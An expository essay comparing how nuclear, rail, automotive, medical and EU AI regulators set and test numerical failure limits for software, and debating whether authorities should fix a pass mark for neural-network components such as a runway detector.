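In its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers 10⁻⁴ failures per demand the lowest figure that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system "with current techniques". The guide says that better software engineering could one day support a lower one. The limit covers the whole system, including its software, and the next table shows how it fits with the limits for less critical systems.

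| Class of system | Techniques expected | Usual claim, failures per demand | Best claim, failures per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important to safety) | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

The runway detector's threshold of 10⁻⁴ was a minimum standard of performance, whereas this limit restricts what the rest of the safety case may assume. A developer whose test results suggested 10⁻⁶ would still have to use 10⁻⁴. When ONR reviewed the AP1000 reactor, it found that the designer, Westinghouse, had assumed a probability of about 10⁻⁵ for software faults that disable the whole protection system. ONR compared this with the 10⁻⁴ limit and asked for a study of whether the design had enough margin to accept a higher probability.

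Even a claim that a computer-based system works nine times in ten needs a justification with two parts, or "legs". The first, production excellence, shows that the developers specified, built and tested the system well. The second consists of independent checks on the finished system, including analysis of its source code where possible. If these checks find many faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the whole production process for similar errors, and then repeat as many of the checks as necessary.

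ONR highly recommends statistical testing to support the engineering evidence, not replace it. Nuclear regulators from several countries have likewise taken the common position that an assessment of software can't be limited to testing the end product.

To support 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, ONR expects about 46,000 tests without a failure. The separate calculation of a plant's overall risk uses best estimates, and for this ONR may accept 50% confidence, which requires about 7,000 such tests.

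The tests must resemble real demands and occur in the same proportions, and every test must begin with the system in the same state. ONR considers statistical testing suitable only for systems that act on demand. A reactor protection system meets these conditions fairly well because it can be reset between tests and its inputs are physical measurements. A network that continuously steers a vehicle would not meet them unless developers defined a demand as something like a whole approach or journey.

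*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* shows how much the conclusions drawn from testing depend on whether the tests are independent. If tests are so similar that they all give the same result, a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ passes any number of them with probability 0.9999, so 46,000 successes are no more informative than one.

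An assessor who allows that test results may be positively correlated can lose confidence in the system as successes accumulate, because a very long run without failure can be a sign that the tests are all easy or that the checking equipment misses failures. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, this does not happen if the assessor starts with some belief that the system has no faults.

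### Sizewell B

The British approach took shape during the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The overall requirement was that the reactor's protection should fail on no more than one demand in ten million, or 10⁻⁷. ONR describes how two systems shared it:

10⁻³ (software-based primary system) × 10⁻⁴ (secondary system) = 10⁻⁷

The secondary system used simple hardware without software, so the designers could argue that the two systems were unlikely to fail on the same demand. The figures for the two systems can be multiplied only if this is true. ONR says it remains an open question how to demonstrate this for two complex computer systems. When a function needs a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, ONR normally expects one of the systems to be simple hardware. It may accept two different computer systems, but only after a detailed examination of the particular case.

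The software at Sizewell B had to meet only the less demanding of the two targets because a separate, simpler system could shut down the reactor. This arrangement is a more useful precedent for a learned component than the 10⁻⁴ limit.

According to UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, the regulator still required the operator to make an acceptable safety case before it would agree to the software's use. It also sought excellent production, independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a planned programme to test a representative set of the equipment with a test rig built by Rolls-Royce and Associates.

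To support 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, a developer needs 4,603 tests without a failure, so a campaign of about 5,000 is a natural choice. EDF and AREVA later proposed to run that many on the protection equipment for another reactor, the UK EPR. According to ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, they might also run 50,000 on a simulator. If no test failed, the 5,000 tests would support a limit of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, and the 50,000 would support a limit of 9.2 × 10⁻⁵. The second limit would also depend on how closely the simulator matched the equipment.

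### What such tests find

The energy company EDF uses statistical testing on smaller devices in its British nuclear stations, mostly to support claims of about 10⁻² per demand. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes several cases.

One set of tests covered relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, which move coolant through a reactor. The tests showed with high confidence that the failure probability was below 10⁻². They cost between £50,000 and £70,000, and took three to six months to specify and about another six to run and analyse. The zero-failure rule requires only 459 tests to show this at 99% confidence, so most of the effort presumably went into designing realistic tests and a way to judge the results.

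In another case, two devices worked in sequence to detect a sudden change in strain and raise an alarm. EDF needed a failure probability of 10⁻² for the pair but could not run enough tests on both together. It tested each device about 3,000 times, including under simulated broken wires and power failures. At 99% confidence, 3,000 tests without a failure support a limit of about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for each device. The two limits add up to 3 × 10⁻³, well below the target, although there is up to a 2% chance that at least one of them is wrong.

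The strain detector failed some of its first tests. It missed some changes just beyond the alarm threshold because it rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds, which EDF had not known. EDF changed the setting and ran a completely new set of tests, and the device passed them all.

EDF also runs tests that focus on difficult situations. For example, it restarted the speed drives of gas circulator motors while the motors were still turning at various speeds. Kuball says such tests build confidence in how a device handles those situations but don't support a failure probability, because they don't reflect how often each situation occurs.

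### The nuclear regulator's position on AI

ONR has set no separate figure for neural networks. British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and to explain in a safety case how they have done so. *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026), a report on seven months of discussions with other regulators and industry, found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses of AI would be incompatible with this framework. The project considered two applications of frozen networks trained on labelled images, with examples such as finding defects in radiographs and sorting waste. ONR (2026) stresses that the findings are not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team would judge any real application.

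The same report summarises ONR-commissioned research, which had not yet found a suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. ONR says it now sees signs that a suitable design of the surrounding system could justify some applications. In the near term, it expects the evidence to be defined separately for each application, in proportion to the AI's role and the risk.

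One of the commissioned studies, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), recommends analysing the whole system before the learned component. It questions how much testing can achieve when nobody has fully specified what the network should do. It also says that assuring a network that keeps learning in operation is infeasible in most cases, because the operator would have to show that every possible change was safe.

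The radiograph example shows how hard it could be to support a numerical claim, even for a modest application. Good manufacturing leaves few real defects to train and test on. If a network found all the defects in 100 independent radiographs, the upper 95% limit on its probability of missing one would still be about 3%. ONR suggests considering synthetic images or data from other applications, but the operator would then have to show that these resemble the defects that matter. The operator would also have to balance missed defects against false alarms, which cause unnecessary work.

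ONR's 10⁻⁴ limit covers any single computer-based safety system, so it would apply to one containing a neural network. Reaching the limit would be much harder than with conventional software, because the usual source-code analysis would reveal little about the network's weights.

### Rail

EU law sets a figure of 10⁻⁹ for railways that resembles aviation's limit for catastrophic failure conditions. It appears in Regulation 402/2013 on risk assessment, as amended in 2015, which gives two design targets:

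- If a failure could credibly lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, it should occur no more than 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour.
- If a failure could credibly lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, it should occur no more than 10⁻⁷ times per operating hour.

Because of the word "directly", developers can take into account a driver or a separate system that would normally prevent the accident, and the target may then not apply to the failure.

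The targets apply to functions of electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. They do not cover purely mechanical systems, and they do not set a limit on accidents across a country's railways. They exist mainly so that a system approved in one member state can be accepted in another without having to meet stricter requirements.

An applicant must show that the function meets its target and, separately, that suitable safety and quality processes control systematic faults. As in IEC 61508, the target therefore does not require measuring a software failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Neither requirement would cover the misreadings of a neural network that looked for obstacles on the track in camera images. These misreadings occur when all the hardware works, and the established processes for railway software were not designed to control them.

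### Cars

The best-known figures for cars come from ISO 26262, the industry's standard for functional safety. It grades hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding. At level D, random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, and at levels B and C less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour. The standard sets no target failure rate for software, which is again subject to development requirements.

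A perception network can miss a pedestrian without any hardware fault or programming mistake. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, covers hazards from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, for example when glare degrades a camera's image. Manufacturers have to choose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in vehicles but doesn't set a universal pass mark. The target of 10⁻⁹ per hour that Levy and Perl use for pedestrian braking doesn't correspond to any figure in ISO 26262, whose strictest value is ten times higher and applies to hardware failures.

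Regulation 2022/1426, under which the EU approves fully automated vehicles, suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for introducing an automated driving system, based on accident data for existing vehicles. The manufacturer may use other measures if it can show that the system poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

This number covers deaths from any failure of the driving system, so it does not translate directly into an error rate for a network. It is also hard to test before launch. By the zero-failure rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to support it at 95% confidence, which would take a thousand vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, about eight years. Manufacturers therefore combine road tests with simulation, track tests and an audit of how they manage safety.

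Other rules compare the system with a human driver. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, the system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The regulation includes a model of a skilled driver to help decide which collisions are preventable. In one version, when another car cuts in, the model driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising the danger. If the model driver would avoid the collision, the automated system should too.

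Such a comparison gives a clear result for each scenario but no overall failure probability, because it doesn't include how often each scenario occurs. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and monitoring in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human benchmark, requiring safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

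### Medical devices

Regulators of medical devices accept learned components with error rates that would not be allowed in a reactor's protection system. For software that diagnoses a disease, the usual evidence is a clinical study that estimates the software's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). Both estimates are reported with confidence intervals, usually at the 95% level.

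IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is an early example. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018, after a trial that produced results for 819 people.

| | People | Correct results | Proportion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease (sensitivity) | 198 | 173 | 87.4% | About 82% to 92% |
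| Without the disease (specificity) | 621 | 556 | 89.5% | About 87% to 92% |

The trial's stated goals were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The confidence interval for specificity lies entirely above its goal. The observed sensitivity also exceeded its goal, but its interval extends below 85%, so these results alone don't show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is at least 85%.

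The software missed one in eight people with the disease. That can be acceptable because many people with diabetes do not get regular eye examinations, the disease usually develops slowly, and people who test negative are told to repeat the test in a year. Failing to detect a runway leaves much less time for correction. If a regulator demanded a sensitivity of 0.9999, the software would have to be tested on about 30,000 people with the disease and identify all of them correctly. If the proportion of participants with the disease were the same as in this trial, that would take about 124,000 participants.

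The US rule for this type of software requires evidence of sensitivity and specificity but sets no minimum for either. The regulator judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the stated use. Unlike ISO 26262's hardware figures, sensitivity and specificity describe the software's errors, and they are measured on the kind of patients the device is meant for.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors and sets special requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, high-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as transport, or in products, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery.

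Article 15 requires such systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example through backups. Developers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy and requires no confidence level. A developer could meet the duty to declare accuracy by stating 95% or 99.99%, but would still have to show that the level was appropriate.

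Amendments approved in June 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk requirements. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the amendments, the Act also no longer applies directly to products under the machinery regulation. The Commission can instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules. Where the law on medical devices, lifts or toys has similar AI requirements, the Commission can limit the Act's application to avoid duplication. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, trains or cars either, because the Act leaves it to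 sector rules to apply its requirements to them, as EASA's proposal would for aviation.

### The figures compared

The next table sets out what each number covers and how an applicant can show that a system meets it.

| Regime | Number | Unit | Does it bind software? | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, boundary of SIL 3 and 4 | 10⁻⁴ | Dangerous failures per demand | Through required rigour, with no measured software failure rate | Hardware calculations and recommended development techniques; statistical tests can add support |
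| British nuclear regulation | 10⁻⁴, best claim for one computer-based system | Failures per demand | Yes, as part of the whole system | Production excellence and independent checks, often with statistical tests |
| EU railways | 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷, depending on the accident | Failures of a function per operating hour | Through safety and quality processes | Failure analysis of the function and control of systematic faults |
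| ISO 26262, level D | 10⁻⁸ | Random hardware failures per hour that violate a safety goal | No | Hardware calculations; separate development requirements for software |
| EU automated vehicles | 10⁻⁷, indicative | Deaths per hour of operation | Yes, through the result for the whole driving system | Accident data, simulation, track and road tests, safety audit |
| UN Regulation 157 | No overall failure rate | Preventable collisions in given scenarios | Yes | Tests and comparison with a model driver |
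| US retinal diagnosis software | No general minimum; trial goals of 85% and 82.5% for IDx-DR | Share of people with and without the disease | Yes | Clinical study with confidence intervals |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None | Accuracy measure that the developer declares | Yes, for high-risk systems the article covers | Technical documentation and testing suited to the use |

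## Whether a regulator should set a number for a network

Most existing rules either leave the threshold for a learned component to the applicant or set a figure for a whole system. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the component's threshold itself. Their argument has four premises:

1. Present laws demand acceptable risk without defining it in numbers. Their examples include the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI.
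2. A public authority can fix an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an input domain, ε, before anyone tests the system.
3. A statistical test can then pass or fail the system without access to the network's weights.
4. Independent bodies can audit the result and repeat the test against the same δ and ε.

They conclude that high-risk systems should pass such a test before entering service, and again after every material update.

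The second premise is the strongest. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which allows some accidents in return for mobility. Engineers can't derive that trade-off from test data, and a developer has a conflict of interest in choosing it. Levy and Perl therefore call for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates, after which bodies such as ISO and EUROCAE would write the agreed values into standards.

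The third premise does not depend on RoMA, the curve-fitting tool they propose. For a δ of 10⁻⁴, an authority could simply count failures.

The fourth premise needs qualifying, because a repeated test can give a different result from the first by chance. Suppose a runway detector fails on 1 approach in 20,000, half the permitted rate of 10⁻⁴. It has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a failure, so if the test is run twice, there is about a 35% chance that only one of the runs will be free of failures. If the first run has no failures and the second has one, the 60,000 approaches together still show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the permitted rate. The authority would need to decide in advance how to combine repeated tests.

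Levy and Perl's pedestrian-braking case is only an illustration, which they did not run on a deployed system.

### Objections to a fixed number

One objection to setting a number is that it invites false precision if nobody can measure it. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that statistical models give exaggerated confidence in software. Suppose a program counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows on run 65,536. After 65,535 successful runs, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, yet the next run is certain to fail.

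In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply that such examples misuse the method, and that ways of testing software with memory have existed since at least 1997. Ladkin (2022) also argues, in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, that the examples violate the Bernoulli model's conditions. A frozen network that processes each image separately has no such counter. The tracker that combines its detections has memory, so developers should test complete approaches from realistic starting states.

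Both sides agree that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ before a system enters service. Littlewood and Strigini add that many safety systems have more modest targets, and that statistical testing eventually demonstrated 10⁻³ with high confidence for Sizewell B's software-based protection. Levy and Perl reply that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but for 10⁻⁹ that calculation mainly shows that their test is impossible. The objection therefore holds for the δ in the braking case, but not for a δ of 10⁻⁴ per demand.

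Another objection is that the choice of domain can decide the result. If 1% of approaches are at dusk, the detector that misses the runway on 1 dusk approach in 100 and 1 daylight approach in 100,000 narrowly fails a limit of 1 miss in 10,000. If the domain excludes dusk, the same detector passes with a miss rate one-tenth of the limit. Levy and Perl allow developers to narrow the domain when RoMA's statistical assumptions fail. They reply that the certificate would identify the uncertified conditions, that high-risk uses might require full coverage, and that a runtime monitor could trigger a fallback when conditions are outside the domain.

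This reply works if the operator can enforce the domain's boundary. The operator can use a clock and a table of sunset times to keep the detector off at dusk. Excluding dirty lenses would require a monitor that recognises them, but the three monitors in Dario and colleagues' experiment together missed about half of the detector's errors. An authority could refuse to narrow a domain without evidence that the aircraft will stay inside it.

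A fixed figure may also encourage developers to game the test. Levy and Perl present retraining and retesting after a failure as an advantage because it suits frequent software updates. But a detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each zero-failure test. Over 14 attempts on fresh data, its chance of passing at least once is above 50%, even if retraining never improves it. Levy and Perl say outsiders can guard against weak self-certification by checking the test against public parameters. This would expose a false result, but it would not expose a lucky one unless developers also had to report every failed attempt.

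Finally, a limit for the network alone can discourage safeguards outside it. In the earlier risk budget, the detector could fail on 10⁻⁴ of approaches with an independent second guidance channel, but only 10⁻⁷ without one. A universal limit of 10⁻⁴ would let a manufacturer remove the second channel and still pass, although the risk would be 1,000 times the allowance. Levy and Perl reply that δ would serve as the baseline for a safety monitor, which could bring the vehicle to a safe state. However, the monitor would not affect the pass mark.

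Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) explains that a monitor checking a few safety requirements can be much simpler than the system it watches, so engineers have a better chance of showing that it is free of faults. An authority could preserve the incentive to add such safeguards by setting its limit on the failure condition and deriving the network's threshold from the whole design.

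### Assurance by process

DO-178C relies on rigorous development instead of a measured failure rate. Daniels and Tudor defend this approach and want more formal proof and better requirements. They argue that nearly 30 years of service show that the standard's objectives are sufficient for aircraft software.

Rushby uses a simple formula to ask how work on correctness can make failures rare:

P(failure on a demand) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if it is imperfect)

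"Imperfect" here means that the software would cause a safety failure if it ran for long enough. Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect, so they set the first factor, the probability of imperfection, to 1 and ask for tests that limit the second, the probability that imperfect software fails, typically to 10⁻³. Aircraft certification in effect sets the second factor to 1 and relies on development work to make the first very small.

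Rushby doubts that this work achieves a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Several serious incidents involved software with far less than a billion hours of service, so the rate for recent software may be 10⁻⁷ or worse. Extensive testing of complete aircraft might account for a factor of 10⁻³, which leaves a probability of about 10⁻⁴ that level A software is imperfect. These rough estimates give 0.9999 another meaning, the probability that a program contains no dangerous flaw.

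A runway detector will misread some images, so the first factor, the probability that it can fail at all, is 1. The safety argument therefore needs a limit on the second factor, the probability that it fails on a given use if it can fail, and a good development process can't replace measuring that probability.

The evidence that the process works is also weaker than its reputation suggests. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, which covers the standard's previous edition, Daniels (2014) found no public data on the defect rates its levels achieve. One study of military transport software found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. Daniels proposed an experiment in which teams would check the same open-source program to different levels and compare the defects they found. Daniels worried that if nobody knows why the standard works, the industry could drop something essential.

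Littlewood and Strigini point out that citing 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument. To complete it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and did so because of the standard.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the software record

Levy and Perl cite Rushby's 2011 paper for the claim that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That paper predates two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) reports that 189 people died near Jakarta in October 2018 and 157 near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Authorities grounded the aircraft that month. The US regulator approved it again after 20 months, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021).

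Both accidents involved MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. It used a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Daniels and Tudor explain that the software implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after the sensor failed. MSDN Magazine reports that MCAS acted on a single sensor. Each activation could move the horizontal stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, but the documents submitted to the FAA gave 0.6 degrees.

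Daniels and Tudor say that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because DO-178B or DO-178C software failed to implement its requirements. That narrow claim holds, but the broader claim that software has caused no crashes is misleading, since the 737 MAX software did what its specification required and 346 people died.

A correctly implemented software requirement had also contributed to an earlier accident. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight.

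Aviation's safety record gives little support to numerical thresholds for software either, because DO-178 sets no failure rate for software. Levy and Perl nonetheless treat the record as proof that such thresholds can work for complex systems. The record also includes flights that pilots rescued. In 2005, a faulty flight-data unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight, and the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

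If testers had taken the expected outputs for MCAS from its requirements, the software would have passed every test, and a pass mark would not have caught the flaw. Similarly, if the developers of a runway detector label a taxiway as a runway in both the training and test images, the detector can score 0.9999 by repeating their mistake. Testers need to derive the correct answers from the hazard and include tests with failed sensors.

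### Comparison with existing performance

Some regulators judge a new system against what it replaces. Road regulators, for example, compare automated vehicles with a competent human driver, and aviation's 10⁻⁹ target also began as a comparison with earlier aircraft. This approach bases the allowed risk on experience and accounts for accidents that a new system prevents.

Rushby credits the enhanced ground-proximity warning system, which depends on software, with largely eliminating accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. These accidents had caused half of all aviation deaths. A regulator who considered only the warning system's own errors would have missed most of its effect on safety.

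People and networks can also differ in how often they repeat the same error, which an average doesn't show. Suppose pilots misjudge 1 approach in 5,000 in certain conditions and a detector misjudges 1 in 10,000. The detector halves the number of errors, but every aircraft that carries it may make the same error at the same runway in the same light. *Science of Safe AI* points out that a fleet of cars with a shared fault can do more harm than one bad driver. A regulator using this standard would therefore need to limit repeated failures as well as the average error rate.

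The comparison also requires good data on existing performance in the same conditions. Levy and Perl note that AI is entering areas such as emergency response and urgent medical triage, where there is no accident record to derive an acceptable rate from.

### Downer's argument from stable designs

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), the sociologist John Downer argues that aviation's reliability does not come mainly from tests. He starts from what philosophers call the problem of relevance, which is that engineers can't be certain a test resembles real use in every way that matters. When the FAA tests engines by firing dead birds into them, for example, experts dispute the type, number and speed of the birds. Such doubts matter little for an ordinary product, but they can undermine a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

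Calculations that multiply the failure probabilities of parallel components raise the same difficulty, because they assume independence.

Yet airliners have generally proved as reliable as regulators predicted. Downer's explanation has three parts:

- **Stable designs.** New airliners differ little from their predecessors. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before adopting them.
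- **Long service.** Large numbers of similar aircraft reveal rare problems that tests miss.
- **Learning from failures.** Investigators trace accidents to specific causes, and designers correct them. The loss of two Comets in the 1950s showed that square window corners concentrated stress.

On this account, regulators infer a new airliner's reliability mostly from the record of earlier ones, even if the paperwork suggests otherwise. Downer's main exception is Concorde, a radically new design that had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. One crash is little data, but even the lower 95% limit on the crash rate is about one in a million flights, some ten times the risk implied by a figure Downer quotes for ordinary airline travel. Downer concludes that regulators should have refused to approve Concorde because its design had too little precedent.

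Neural networks fit this pattern poorly. Identical copies of a frozen detector could build up a service record quickly, but retraining the detector to correct a misreading would make that record weaker evidence of its reliability.

The 737 MAX complicates Downer's argument, because it was a new version of an aircraft with a long service history. Downer acknowledges that even modest changes carry some uncertainty, and MCAS shows how large the consequences can be. The argument is also much weaker against a target of 10⁻⁴ than against one of 10⁻⁹, because ordinary testing can support the less demanding target if the test conditions are realistic.

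### A detector that reaches 0.9999 and no more

Suppose tests show that a runway detector succeeds on at least 0.9999 of approaches, with 95% confidence, and nobody can support a stronger claim. The next table shows what each position implies for two possible uses. Except for Levy and Perl, the people who hold these positions were not writing about this kind of certificate, so the decisions in the table are inferred from their arguments.

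| Position | The detector lands the aircraft with no other safeguard | The detector advises a pilot or works with independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A public threshold (Levy and Perl) | Refuse if δ is 10⁻⁹ per hour | Certify if the authority has set δ at 10⁻⁴ per approach or higher |
| Assurance by process (Daniels and Tudor) | Refuse, because the figure does not show that the requirements are safe | Give the figure little weight and decide on the requirements and development work |
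| Statistical evidence for modest claims (Littlewood and Strigini) | Refuse, because the evidence falls far short of the target | Accept a claim of 10⁻⁴ if the other safeguards provide the rest of the protection |
| Comparison with existing performance | Refuse, because conventional automatic landing systems must meet limits of about one in a million | Approve if pilots land more safely with the detector than without it |
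| Stable designs and long service (Downer) | Refuse, because the technology has no comparable service record | Allow uses in which failures do little harm, keep the design fixed and investigate every failure |

The positions differ more over what would justify giving the detector a larger role. Levy and Perl would let its developers retrain it and submit it to a stricter test. Daniels and Tudor would look for better requirements and proofs. Littlewood and Strigini would combine further failure-free operation with other evidence, while Downer would wait for a long service record. That could take decades. A fleet making 200 approaches a day would need about 41 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶ per approach, and the developers could not retrain the detector during that time.
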